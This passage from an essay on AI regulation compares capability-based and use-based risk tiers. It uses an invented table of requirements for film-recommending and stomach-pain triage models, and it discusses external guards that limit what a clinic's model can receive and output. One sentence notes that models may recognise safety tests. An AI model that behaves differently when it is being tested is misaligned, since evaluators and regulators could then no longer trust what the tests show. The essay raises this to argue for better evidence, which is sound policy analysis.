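They criticise the commitments that frontier developers made at an AI summit in Seoul for focusing on existential risks (threats to humanity as a whole) and neglecting everyday failures. They also argue that risks of that size would call for stronger assurance than aircraft software requires, yet developers rely on tests and on teams that try to provoke bad behaviour.

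Both criticisms are reasonable, but they do not make capability tiers unnecessary. The clinic's external guard protects its patients but does not stop a criminal who gets access to the model by another route. The evidence is weak, but that is a reason to demand better evidence about capabilities, especially if models can recognise the tests.

### Using both kinds of tier

The two kinds of tier call for different evidence. Proof that a model cannot help to build weapons is not evidence that it can recognise appendicitis. It would therefore be a mistake here for a regulator to apply only the higher tier, as SORA does with ground and air risk. It makes more sense to apply both sets of requirements side by side, as in this invented scheme.

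| System | Requirements from capability | Requirements from use |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model that recommends films | Few | Few |
| Less capable model that assesses stomach pain | Few | Error rates for each patient group, external guard, nurse's review |
| Highly capable model that recommends films | Safeguards against misuse, protection of the weights | Few |
| Highly capable model that assesses stomach pain | Safeguards against misuse, protection of the weights | Error rates for each patient group, external guard, nurse's review |

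According to Casper and Mindermann, an official Chinese governance framework already classifies systems by how critical the setting is, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it. An agent would also need requirements for its autonomy, such as limits on which tools it can use and how long it can run before a checkpoint.

A narrow ODD should reduce capability-based requirements only where something outside the model enforces it. Suppose the clinic's server sends the model only the eight answers on the form and shows the patient only "ambulance", "appointment" or "wait". Nobody can then get weapon instructions through the clinic's website, however capable the model is, so the clinic should not have to test for that. The model's developer should still test for it, because other customers can send the model whatever they like.
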